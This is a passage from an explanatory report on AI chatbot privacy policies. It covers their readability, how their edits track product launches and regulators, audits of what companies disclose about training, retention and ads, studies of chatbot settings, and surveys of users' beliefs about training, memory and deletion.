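The trend within the AI companies' own policies is also hard to interpret. OpenAI supplied 22 of the 74 versions, and ByteDance supplied one. Companies joined the sample at different times, with xAI's unusually long policy first appearing in November 2023 and Alibaba's in January 2025. The yearly median could therefore rise between 2023 and 2025 either because existing policies became harder to read or because companies with harder policies joined. Plotting each company's policy against its own earlier versions would separate these two causes.

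The share of sentences that were hedged fell from 81% to 75%, but the average number of hedging words per policy rose from around 200 to around 300, and their share of all words stayed flat. Companies have therefore either concentrated hedging words in particular sentences or written shorter sentences, and neither would make their commitments firmer. In general software policies, 72% of sentences were hedged in 2021, so there is little evidence that AI companies are especially vague.

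### Why the wording is vague, and when it changes

Tao and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of language models is hard to describe precisely without oversimplifying, that companies prefer broad wording that works under many countries' laws, and that products change so fast that a concrete statement may soon be false. They did not test these possible reasons.

The unpredictability of models could explain why a policy hedges about whether a chatbot will repeat someone's personal details, but not why it gives a vague retention period, which the company sets itself. The edits provide better evidence for the other two reasons. OpenAI renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced mentions of the California statute with "local law", so that one passage could cover several states. Mistral's policy once said that the company "does not collect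 private or customer data". When it launched its product in December 2023, it had to replace this clear sentence with a description of the data it collected.

Some changes seem to reflect a company's doubts about its own promises. Mistral first said it used "best practices" to filter personal information from public data, but later changed this to "good practices". In its European policy, OpenAI removed the "may" from a sentence beginning "we may aggregate", then restored it in a later version. A company may also borrow wording from a competitor. A clause about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in xAI's October 2024 policy closely resembles one that Anthropic published in March 2023.

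Anyone who wants to track how a notice changes can reuse the method that found these edits. Tao and colleagues split each version into sentences and ignored exact matches. They paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one, and counted it as modified if the similarity score was above 0.5 and as deleted otherwise. They counted any new sentences left over as additions. They found 3,463 edits this way. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by topic and agreed on 92.8% of them. The largest group concerned data the company itself collects, and sections for particular regions and audiences also changed often.

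The researchers then compared the dates of the edits with those of 18 product launches and regulatory actions. Edits tied to a launch usually coincided with it, while those tied to a regulatory action came later. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and of model training one month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europe almost three months after the Irish regulator went to court in August 2024 over the use of X users' data to train Grok. A 2023 US executive order on AI had no visible effect, perhaps because it mostly addressed federal agencies.

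The paper's summary calls launches and regulators the "primary drivers" of edits, although its main text says the matching dates show correlation and do not prove cause. That caution is right, especially for launches, because a company that releases something every few weeks will have a launch close to almost any edit. The case for regulators is stronger where the new text addresses the complaint, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Either way, a data-use explanation needs to be checked against the policy at every launch.

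### From words to minutes

The average policy in Tao and colleagues' collection takes 14 minutes to read at 238 words per minute, compared with 9 minutes for the 2019 average. Policies from large companies with many products take much longer. TechRadar's *You need a whole workweek every month to read privacy policies* reports NordVPN's counts for popular websites. *Who has 14 hours to read privacy policies?*, from the Australian consumer group CHOICE, includes Microsoft's policy.

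| Privacy policy | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (average of versions to 2025) | 2,462 | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI (average of versions to 2025) | 2,797 | 12 minutes |
| Anthropic (average of versions to 2025) | 3,768 | 16 minutes |
| xAI (average of versions to 2025) | 5,646 | 24 minutes |
| Average of 20 popular US websites | 6,938 | 29 minutes |
| Meta's social media platforms | 19,434 | 82 minutes |
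| Microsoft | over 90,000 | over 6 hours |

By this measure, the specialist AI companies have fairly short policies. Users have the most to read when their chatbot comes from a company that also runs a social network or sells an operating system. Tao and colleagues' average excludes Meta's and Google's main policies. Studies also need to report length and readability separately. In NordVPN's study, Meta's policy and X's 4,175-word policy both received a "fairly difficult" rating, though Meta's takes more than four times as long to read.

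*Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026), published on 23 September, gives a higher figure for chatbots. At 238 words per minute, 20 minutes is 4,760 words, 42% more than Tao and colleagues' mean of 3,346. The policies may have grown since August 2025, or the count may include companies like Meta and Microsoft, or supplementary documents. A slower reading speed could also explain the difference, since 3,346 words take 20 minutes at 167 words per minute. The headline can't be used as a measurement without the original study, which would show which companies, documents and reading speed were used. A Web3 Foundation press release on a similar theme, *10 DÍAS PARA LEER LAS POLÍTICAS DE PRIVACIDAD DEL DÍA DIGITAL NORMAL* (2026), is easily mistaken for the source, but it came out five days later and its estimate of more than ten working days covers all the fine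 print that a British family meets.

Estimates of this kind go back to 2008, when Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, of Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited once a year, and what that time was worth. According to Out-Law News, they timed 93 people who skimmed a 934-word policy and answered multiple-choice questions about it. Most took three to six minutes, but some took less than one and others up to 42. Adhikari and colleagues report the resulting estimate as at least 181 hours a year per person, with an average policy of just over 2,500 words. McDonald and Cranor valued that time at $652 billion a year nationally.

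Those totals describe the web of 2008 and depend on how many sites a person visited, so they hardly apply to someone who uses two chatbots. The timings are still useful for checking estimates of reading time. If reading time grows in proportion to length, the same people would need between 11 and 21 minutes to read a policy of 3,346 words, so a single number such as "14 minutes" is falsely precise.

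Hardly anyone spends that long. *Who reads privacy notices and why do we have them*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes a study in which people signing up for a fictitious social network spent 73 seconds on a privacy notice that would have taken about 30 minutes to read properly. At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 290 words in 73 seconds, which is less than a tenth of the average policy in Tao and colleagues' collection.

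## Checking whether the documents and settings answer a user's questions

To find omissions that readability scores don't detect, an auditor can start with the user's questions and search the policy, help articles and settings for an answer to each. This is slow because someone has to open every link, but it shows the company what information is missing.

### The questions and what to record

Eight questions cover most of what can happen to the depot worker's message.

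| Question | What a full answer contains |
|---|---|
| Does the company train its models on my chats? | Yes or no, and what happens if I do nothing |
| How long does it keep them? | A period for chats I keep, chats I delete and chats it flags |
| Who can read them? | Staff, contractors or nobody, and their reasons |
| What about files, images and voice? | Whether the rules for typed text apply |
| Does it train on children's chats? | The minimum age, and the rule for teenagers |
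| Does it use my data from its other products? | Which products, and for what |
| Does it use my chats for advertising? | Whether they affect the ads I see, and what advertisers receive |
| How do I refuse? | The steps, what the refusal covers, and the exceptions |

The auditor first has to fix the country and account type, as for a word count, and also the user's age. For each question, the auditor records the company's exact words, the document they come from, how many links separate it from the main privacy policy, any document that conflicts with it, and the date. If the auditor finds no answer, they list the documents they searched so that someone else can check.

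It helps to record what happens if the user does nothing, because people easily confuse "opt-in" and "opt-out". In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats unless users refused. It had previously needed their explicit permission. King and colleagues describe this change correctly in their main text but reverse it in a footnote. They also use the label "Not Specified" both for silence and for ambiguous wording such as "may". These need separate labels, because the company has to add a sentence in the first case and change one in the second.

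### Six developers in May 2025

King and colleagues did an audit much like this one. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. By some estimates, these six companies' chatbots have nearly 90% of the US market. They wanted to know whether each company trains on chats, what other personal data it trains on, and how users can refuse.

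The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. Some of those documents were not specific enough, so they also opened new accounts and collected whatever the companies linked to during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They marked up the resulting 28 documents by hand against a list of practices. The list came mainly from the California statute, with some additions from the GDPR and new categories for practices specific to language models. A second team member reviewed each person's coding. The team avoided using language models for this work because a model might invent findings.

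| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trains on data from its other products | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
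| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers still counted Amazon among the six that train by default, because of the notice in its chat window. They added Anthropic's later change of policy to its entry before publication.

The table lists three companies as keeping chats indefinitely, while the main text describes all six as keeping *some* chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Both can be true if the table describes ordinary chats. "Indefinitely" also means different things at different companies. OpenAI's users can usually end the storage by deleting the chat, but Meta said it keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", which doesn't tell users how to end it.

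King and colleagues also concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but the evidence varies. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it because the companies accepted users from age 13 and did not describe treating them differently. The table contradicts this for Amazon, as it records no accounts for that age group. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic didn't accept under-18s, though it didn't verify anyone's age at sign-up.

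The main text also contradicts a second table. According to the text, Amazon and OpenAI may train on uploaded files and Google may train on images, but the table marks files as "Not Specified" for Amazon and OpenAI and images as "No" for Google. Only Microsoft gave clear limits. It excluded the contents of uploaded files, tried to blur faces in images, and said it removed names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training.

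The main result holds despite these slips, since five of the six companies disclosed training in their documents. But the slips suggest that the documents are hard to use. King and colleagues found it challenging to check their own questions across so many pages, and thought that doing so "may be practically impossible" for consumers. An auditor can guard against such slips by quoting the company's sentence beside the "Yes" or "No" in each cell.

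King and colleagues found that nearly every company disclosed practices in secondary documents that it had left out of its main policy. For OpenAI alone, they had to code six documents: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. California's regulations describe a privacy policy as a "comprehensive description" of a business's practices, so they question whether splitting up the information this way is lawful, as well as whether it is useful. They also point out that most companies email users about substantial changes to the main policy but not to the secondary pages.

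The secondary pages are useful because the companies linked to them from the chat window, where users are more likely to have questions, and some were in simpler language than the main policy. King and colleagues would keep these pages but require the main policy to include everything in them. That would make long policies longer, but someone who read only the main policy would no longer miss an exception.

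### What the companies' terms say now

The terms have changed since May 2025, and the latest wording available is newer for some companies than for others. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) dates from 10 September 2026. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has published the policy's wording beside the previous version. The Google and Meta entries below come from King and colleagues' audit and need checking before anyone relies on them.

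| Company and date | Training on chats | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | May train; users can opt out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (retention: undated help article) | May train unless the user opts out | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 30 days after deletion |
| Google, May 2025 | Could train | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 if the user chose; 3 years for reviewed chats |
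| Meta, May 2025 | Could train; no clear opt-out | No fixed period |

OpenAI's help pages now fill some of the gaps that King and colleagues found. OpenAI states in its article on consumer services that it may use files and images to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI also explains that a parent with a linked account can manage whether it may train on the teenager's conversations. This implies that OpenAI may train on them unless someone turns the setting off, so the researchers' inference about OpenAI was probably right.

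Advertising has changed the most. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the 30 April policy was the first in which OpenAI explicitly stated that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside partners for ads elsewhere. In the September version, OpenAI says it personalises ads for users on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings.

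Could the sertraline message affect which ads the depot worker sees? OpenAI promises in its help pages not to share conversations with advertisers, but it could keep that promise and still choose ads based on chats. The policy's table for US states has a single list of data, which includes prompts, and a single list of purposes, which includes personalising ads. Read literally, the table permits OpenAI to use prompts to personalise ads. OpenAI also states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, which may rule out some uses of a health question. The user has to open yet another article, on ads, to look for a direct answer.

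Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which describes the July 2026 version, says that the company doesn't sell user data and that "Claude remains ad-free". The only evidence for Google and Meta is older and less specific. Li and colleagues found that personalised advertising was among the main purposes of data collection across six chatbot platforms, including Gemini and Meta AI, in the winter of 2024–25, but they did not break this down by company.

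Anthropic's documents also conflict on whether it trains on users' chats by default. Under the July policy, the company may do so "unless you opt out", but in its help article Anthropic writes that it will do so if "you choose to allow us". Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) partly explains the difference by describing a pop-up shown to existing users, who had to make a selection after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) nonetheless classes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The auditor can settle the matter for new users by opening an account and checking whether the training setting is already on.

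The conflict over connected services could matter more. In the July policy, Anthropic says that content Claude retrieves from a third-party service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", and that it may train on Inputs. These would seem to include a file from someone's Google Drive. In the help article, however, Anthropic says it excludes raw content from connectors such as Google Drive from training, unless the user copies it into the conversation. The help article is probably the better guide to what the company does, but the policy permits it to train on more.

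In its current article on storage, Anthropic also doesn't state how long it keeps the chats of a user who has opted out of training but deleted nothing. It gives a period of 30 days for chats that the user deletes, whereas King and colleagues reported 30 days for users who had opted out.

OpenAI's articles on files show why every entry needs a date. OpenAI warns on its retention page that deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately, but *How do I delete files I upload?* lists deleting the chat where the user uploaded a file as one way to delete it. The second article has a note about "recent legal developments", so it may predate the separate file library. But OpenAI labels its help articles with phrases like "Updated: 15 days ago", so an auditor can't date a saved copy from its label without also recording the day they saved it.

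Policies change often enough to affect these checks. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy* lists five important changes between May and September 2026. A language model writes the site's summaries and nobody reviews them, so they are useful for finding when the policy changed but not for establishing what changed.

### What the settings let people do

A document may describe controls that the product doesn't offer, so the audit has to include the settings. Between 19 November 2024 and 2 January 2025, Li and colleagues examined the settings of Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi using an application walkthrough, a method in which experts go through a product screen by screen and record what it offers. They tested each platform signed out, with a free account and, where one existed, with a paid account, and used a second account to receive shared chats. They typed short messages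 containing personal details, such as "My name is Johnny", then tried every control they could find.

| Action | What the platforms allowed for chats |
|---|---|
| View | All six showed past chats, and all but Gemini could export the whole history |
| Edit | All but ChatGPT and Pi let users edit their latest message; none allowed changes to earlier ones |
| Delete | Only Character.ai could delete a single message; ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI could delete a chat or the whole history |
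| Share | ChatGPT and Gemini shared whole chats, Meta AI a single exchange, Pi any selection of messages, and Claude items it had generated; Character.ai shared none |

The depot worker therefore could not have deleted the line about sertraline from a ChatGPT chat and kept the rest. Gemini came closer to allowing this, since its activity page let users delete a single exchange or everything from a chosen period.

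Sharing a chat created a copy with its own rules. When a ChatGPT user deleted a shared chat, the link stopped working, but on Gemini the link kept working until the user removed it separately in the settings. ChatGPT had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which let search engines list a shared chat. According to King and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew the feature in 2025 after a public backlash, and Amazon was also posting shared chats for search engines to index, with the user's name removed.

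ChatGPT and Gemini let users control memory by typing ordinary sentences. This is convenient, but it leaves the effect unclear. If the depot worker types "forget this" after the message about sertraline, "this" could mean the fact about the drug or the entire conversation, and "forget" could apply to the saved memory, the stored chat or future training. In the walkthrough, typed commands worked on memories and customised chatbots, but not on the chat history. A successful "forget" would therefore remove the saved memory but leave the original message in the chat history.

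Even within memory, it is hard to predict what a request to forget something will delete. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote each memory from a single message but might put several facts into it. If it had saved "takes sertraline and works nights" as one note, a request to forget the medication might remove the whole note or only the part about sertraline. The user would have to open the memory page to find out.

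Buttons had a similar problem. Li and colleagues distinguish local effects, which are limited to the current chat or screen, from global effects, which apply to all the data the platform stores. They found that only the option to delete all chat history had consistently global effects. On Character.ai, "Remove" only hid a character and its chats, and the user could retrieve them later. When users deleted a chat on ChatGPT, a pop-up directed them to the settings to clear memories from that chat. Gemini's pop-up listed the activity that would be deleted with the chat but didn't mention the saved information that would remain.

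Some of these screens will have changed. No ordinary users took part in the walkthrough, so it can't show how many people misread the controls. An auditor can repeat the test on a current product by telling the chatbot an invented fact, asking it to forget the fact, and then checking the memory page, the chat history, the shared links and a new chat. The auditor can then see what the user can still view or retrieve, but not what remains on the company's servers. Li and colleagues left such hidden mechanisms out of their study because they could not verify them.

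### One row, from question to answer

An adult in the United States who uses a free ChatGPT account in a web browser might ask, "Does OpenAI train on my chats, and how do I stop it?"

In its policy of 10 September 2026, OpenAI lists improving and developing its services among its purposes for using data, with new features as the example. A few paragraphs later, it says it "may" use content to train the models behind ChatGPT and links to instructions for opting out. The words "opt out" imply that training is the default, but OpenAI doesn't say so there.

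OpenAI says more directly in its article on model improvement that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations "unless you opt out", and it refers readers to a second article for the steps. There, OpenAI says that data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. That sentence doesn't mention the Go plan, so an auditor working for a Go user would have to mark the default as implied.

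The exceptions to opting out are harder to find. The policy's paragraph on opting out lists none. Both help articles mention the exception for chats in which the user rated a reply. Only the second article covers Trusted Access programmes, which give people access for more sensitive work such as cyber security. OpenAI may train on content from those sessions even when the user has turned training off. Voice mode has a separate control for training.

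| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Adult, United States, free ChatGPT account, signed in on the web |
| Is there an answer? | Yes |
| Exact words | "we may use Content you provide us to improve our Services" |
| If the user does nothing | OpenAI may train on the chats; the policy implies this and the help articles state it |
| How to refuse | Account menu, Settings, Data controls, turn off "Improve the model for everyone", Done |
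| Where | Training: in the policy. Opt-out instructions: one link away. Exceptions: in help articles only |
| Exceptions | Chats with a rated reply; Trusted Access sessions |
| Do the documents agree? | On the default, yes. On the exceptions, no |
| Date | Policy: 10 September 2026. Help articles: date of the auditor's copy |

The switch's name also deserves a note in the row, because it doesn't contain the word "training" and a user who scans the settings for that word may miss it. King and colleagues also argue that the appeal to "everyone" is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing.

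A writer could turn the row into this answer: "Yes, unless you turn it off. Open Settings, then Data controls, and switch off 'Improve the model for everyone'. This applies to new chats. If you rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on that whole chat. Voice has its own switch." The depot worker doesn't need to know about the Trusted Access exception, but the policy should include it because the policy applies to everyone. OpenAI could correct the policy by adding two sentences, one for each exception, beside the link to the opt-out instructions.

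## Finding out what users believe about their data

An audit shows which facts a company discloses, but not which of them would surprise its users. The European regulators want surprising uses of data near the top of a notice. A writer who guesses what those are may explain what people already know and leave their mistakes uncorrected. The writer therefore has to learn the users' mental models, which are their beliefs, right or wrong, about how the system works.

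Finding out what users believe about their data takes open interviews, followed by a survey. Interviews turn up beliefs that disclosure writers would never have thought to ask about. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each belief is, but a survey can measure this if its answer options include the mistakes people really make.

### Interviews to find the beliefs

An interviewer might ask the depot worker, "What do you think happens to this message after you press send?" The worker can answer freely. An interviewer who asks "Are you worried that the company trains its AI on your messages?" tells the worker about the training before finding out whether they knew of it, and hints that it is worrying.

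For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 and had them draw what happened to their input. Eight pictured a kind of search engine that looks for keywords online or in a database and combines the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, knew that a trained model produces the reply word by word. Four pictured little more than a black box, which one of them called "magic".

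The researchers also asked people how they thought ChatGPT improves. Ten thought their messages became training data. Eight thought the company used the messages only to judge whether an answer had been good. One of those eight could not see how a postcode in her prompt could affect a later reply, so a warning about models repeating personal details would have made no sense to her.

Two of the ten who expected training thought their messages trained a personal version of ChatGPT that nobody else used, which few survey writers would have guessed. One was reluctant to share her account in case other people's messages spoiled it. Both would have answered yes if a survey had asked whether ChatGPT trains on their chats, and it would have scored them as well informed.

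It also helps to give participants a task. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, had 20 participants think aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot, then asked open questions such as "why were these linked websites chosen?" The interviewers explained how to use the product but declined to explain how it worked. They were studying trust in answers, but the method suits data use just as well. An interviewer could ask participants to delete a chat, then say what they think has been deleted and from where. The interviewer should correct any misconceptions only at the end, because once participants learn how deletion works, they can no longer show what they believed before.

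### A survey to count them

The most useful count for a writer comes from *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. The researchers recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Five people first talked through a draft of the survey aloud. Some did not know what model training was, so the researchers added a definition. Fifteen more then tested the layout and length.

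Participants looked at the settings screen of ConvoGenie, an invented chatbot, and chose what they expected each control to do. For the training opt-out, 54.0% correctly expected it to stop future training while the model kept what it had already learned. Another 36.0% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from their data, and 10.0% thought training would continue.

For deletion, the researchers asked when each result would occur.

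| After I delete all my chats | Immediately | Within days | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lose access to them | 90.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| The company's copy is permanently gone | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| The model loses the patterns it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

More than half of the participants expected deleted data to be removed from the model eventually. Their answers about deleting a whole account were similar. Three-quarters also expected the company to delete its own copy immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves up to 30 days, with exceptions.

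Only 28.9% (61 people) had known that they could opt out of training, and 7.1% (15 people) had done so. At least three-quarters of those who knew about the opt-out had therefore not used it. Malki and colleagues report several differences in who opts out by age, education and type of use, but it is hard to draw reliable conclusions from 15 people.

Perhaps most users don't mind how their data is used. Malki and colleagues described ten situations, five of them directly related to chat data, and asked participants whether they had ever thought of each one and how much it worried them.

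| Situation | Had thought of it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| Information stays in the model after the original is deleted | 51.7% | 30.4% |
| Company staff read a user's chats | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| Advertisers buy insights from health chats and target the user | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions from budgeting chats | 19.9% | 59.2% |

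On training with users' chats, 73.9% were not at all concerned or only a little. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public is alarmed by it. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues explained to 16 people in earlier interviews that a model can memorise and repeat its training data, only four became more worried.

People can be unconcerned about training because they misunderstand it. Participants worried much more about information staying in the model, which is a result of training, than about training itself. Malki and colleagues suspect that many took "training" to mean ordinary product improvement. Some may also have been unconcerned because they thought they could undo it later. Comparing levels of concern between people who answered the opt-out question correctly and those who didn't would help to test this, but the researchers looked for differences by demographics and habits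 instead.

A writer explaining data use should neither assume that readers are frightened nor try to frighten them. The writer should give readers the facts they lack, and many may still decide that training on their data is fine.

### How the wording and the sample change the answer

The wording of even a careful survey can influence people's answers. ConvoGenie's switch was labelled "Chat history and training", which resembles the control that ChatGPT had in 2023. People might reasonably expect turning off "history" to erase the past, so fewer than 36% might make that mistake with ChatGPT's present switch, "Improve the model for everyone". Asking *when* the model will lose what it learned also suggests that it will, even though "Never" was one of the options. This may partly explain why 53% of people thought deletion would remove what the model had learned, while only 36% thought opting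 out would. A new survey could give each form of the question to half its participants and compare the answers.

The correct answer also needs careful wording. "My data will not be used to train models in the future" could refer to new chats only or to old chats as well. The companies differ on this point, so new and old chats need separate questions.

Many surveys don't test knowledge. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 US chatbot users whether they felt well informed about how chatbots handle data, and the average was 2.30 out of 5. This is useful, but people can overestimate or underestimate how much they know. Another item read "LLM chatbots always explain how they use and store the information I provide". Because of the word "always", someone who had seen one poor explanation and someone who had never seen any could both disagree. Measures of concern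 don't test knowledge either, because concern can rise when people learn something true or when they believe a rumour.

The samples were also highly educated. Gumusel and colleagues recruited through social media and friends, and 84% of their participants had at least a bachelor's degree. In the UK survey, 71% had a degree. People who answer online questionnaires for money are probably also more familiar with settings menus than most, so the true share who know about the opt-out may well be below 28.9%. Leaving out non-users may also understate privacy concerns. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *"AI is from the devil"*, surveyed 422 people and found that users of online chatbots generally had fewer privacy concerns than non-users. The depot worker's manager, whose name may be in a chat without their knowledge, could be a user or a non-user.

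Quality checks can exclude the people a writer most needs to hear from. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed each participant four privacy controls, then asked them to pick the right definition of each. They excluded anyone who got two or more wrong. This is sensible in a study of attitudes, but it means the 354 participants probably understood the controls better than ordinary users do.

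Even among the participants who remained, there was confusion. One was unsure whether their information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", an uncertainty that also came up in the 2023 interviews. Participants also rated the training opt-out as the least protective of nine controls. The odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. The researchers say the opt-out made people feel less protected, but their model only compares the controls with each other, so it can't show that people felt less protected with an opt-out than with no control. Some participants did write that the opt-out had alerted them to a use of their data they hadn't considered.

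### Beliefs about memory

No survey as careful as Malki and colleagues' has yet measured how common different beliefs about memory features are. The best account is an interview study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the product looks up stored text and adds it to what the model reads. The researchers interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory and found four mental models.

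| Mental model | What the person expects | Compared with the actual feature |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary buffer | The chatbot forgets everything when the chat ends | Wrong when memory is on |
| More training data | Chats become part of the model and may reach other users | Confuses memory with training |
| Active processing | The chatbot summarises chats or picks out facts to keep | Roughly right |
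| No clear idea | Nothing definite | Neither right nor wrong |

These beliefs affect what people do. Some participants opened a new chat to make the chatbot start afresh, which works only if memory is off. People who think memory is training may refuse a useful feature for fear that strangers will see their notes, or turn memory off and believe they have also stopped training.

The participants were between 19 and 27, and most were students, so the study shows that these beliefs exist, but not how common they are. Even the participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) states that "most users" assume sensitive disclosures stay within one chat, but cites earlier work for this rather than measuring users' beliefs. That assumption is out of date, because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika all have long-term memory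 on by default, according to *FORGETMENOT* (2026). Mistral's assistant is the exception.

Other people make the reverse mistake. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which users thought ChatGPT's memory never forgot anything, and most were surprised to learn what it had kept. Evidently both of Lin's groups exist, those who think a chatbot remembers everything and those who think it remembers nothing. A sentence aimed at only one group could strengthen the other's error.

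Users' beliefs about how to delete their data are equally varied. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants suggested using the settings, writing to customer support, closing the browser or telling the chatbot to delete the conversation. The woman who described typing "Delete" to the chatbot said she wouldn't be very confident that it had worked. Li and colleagues' walkthrough showed that her doubt was justified.

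### What people think a chatbot can infer

A user who never states a fact may assume that the chatbot doesn't have it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can tell when a model could infer personal information from a text. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number.) They took 32 short texts from a synthetic dataset, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and location. Each of 240 US participants read four texts and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

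A rating of "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute counted as a hit. Choosing at random among the five options would score 40%, and the participants averaged 48%. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. They also reported leaks where there were none, in as many as 57% of ratings for some combinations of text and attribute. People therefore have trouble telling which details reveal something about them, rather than simply underestimating what chatbots can infer.

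The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Paraphrasing was the most common method, but it often kept the clue. One participant tried to hide a business degree by deleting "career-wise" but left "MBA". Replacing a specific detail with a more general one worked about two-thirds of the time in the sample the researchers examined.

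The test was somewhat artificial. A practice question had already told participants that the texts leaked information, which would encourage them to see more leaks, and the texts were not about them. The texts also give only weak support for some of the "right" answers. One writer says that, after turning 30, they got more respect from people for "driving them around", and the reader is supposed to infer that the writer is a taxi driver. Real users might do better with their own messages because they know their own occupation, or worse because nothing would prompt them to look for leaks. Either way, the common advice to leave out names and addresses would not have protected most of these writers.

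### Which uses people find acceptable

A survey can also ask which uses of data people think are right. Much of this research draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people judge a flow of data by the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects the doctor to tell the pharmacist about a sertraline prescription, but would object if the doctor told the patient's employer the same thing. The theory describes each flow by the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of the transfer, such as consent or confidentiality.

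This theory is hard to apply to chatbots because they don't clearly belong to one setting. Asking a chatbot about sertraline might feel like visiting a doctor, searching the web or writing in a diary. People may bring expectations from those settings that don't apply to chatbots. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier work in which users believed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, protected their chats. HIPAA covers doctors and insurers but usually not general chatbots.

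Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied the theory in an experiment with 300 US ChatGPT users. Each participant read 30 short descriptions of someone sharing their ChatGPT conversations and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the topic of the chats, whether the user had consented or been told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed.

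Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected at least one of the ratings. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. Ratings were no more favourable for a hospital than for an insurance company, or for studying the risks of AI than for personalising adverts.

The effects were small, however. Sharing chats without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100 compared with asking for consent in advance, while telling users without asking them scored almost the same as asking. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2 points. Even with consent and identifying details removed, the model's estimate for a hospital using anonymous chats was only 41, on the disapproving side of neutral.

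Users may still care who gets their data. In Malki and colleagues' survey, concern ranged from 9% for training to 59% for the sale of financial predictions, though those situations differed in several ways, including the harm to the user. Every description in Tran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, involved giving chats to an outside organisation, which participants may have rejected before reading further. The theory also predicts that the effect of the recipient depends on the topic. For example, a hospital might be a fitting recipient for a health question but a strange one for a work report. Tran and colleagues estimated the average effect of each factor and did not test that combination.

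The study also found that 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Almost half (47%) had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, even though participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that their chats would stay private. Their average rating was 40 out of 100.

### Resignation and distrust

Some of these people have given up on protecting their data. Kwesi and colleagues found that 59 of 354 participants (16.7%) thought no control would really protect them. One said of Facebook, "I can't make them delete their copy." In the UK survey, 14 people expressed cynicism or distrust in their written answers. One argued that avoiding chatbots was no protection because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Distrust gave some people a reason to share less, while others shared freely because they reasoned that their data was already all over the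 internet.

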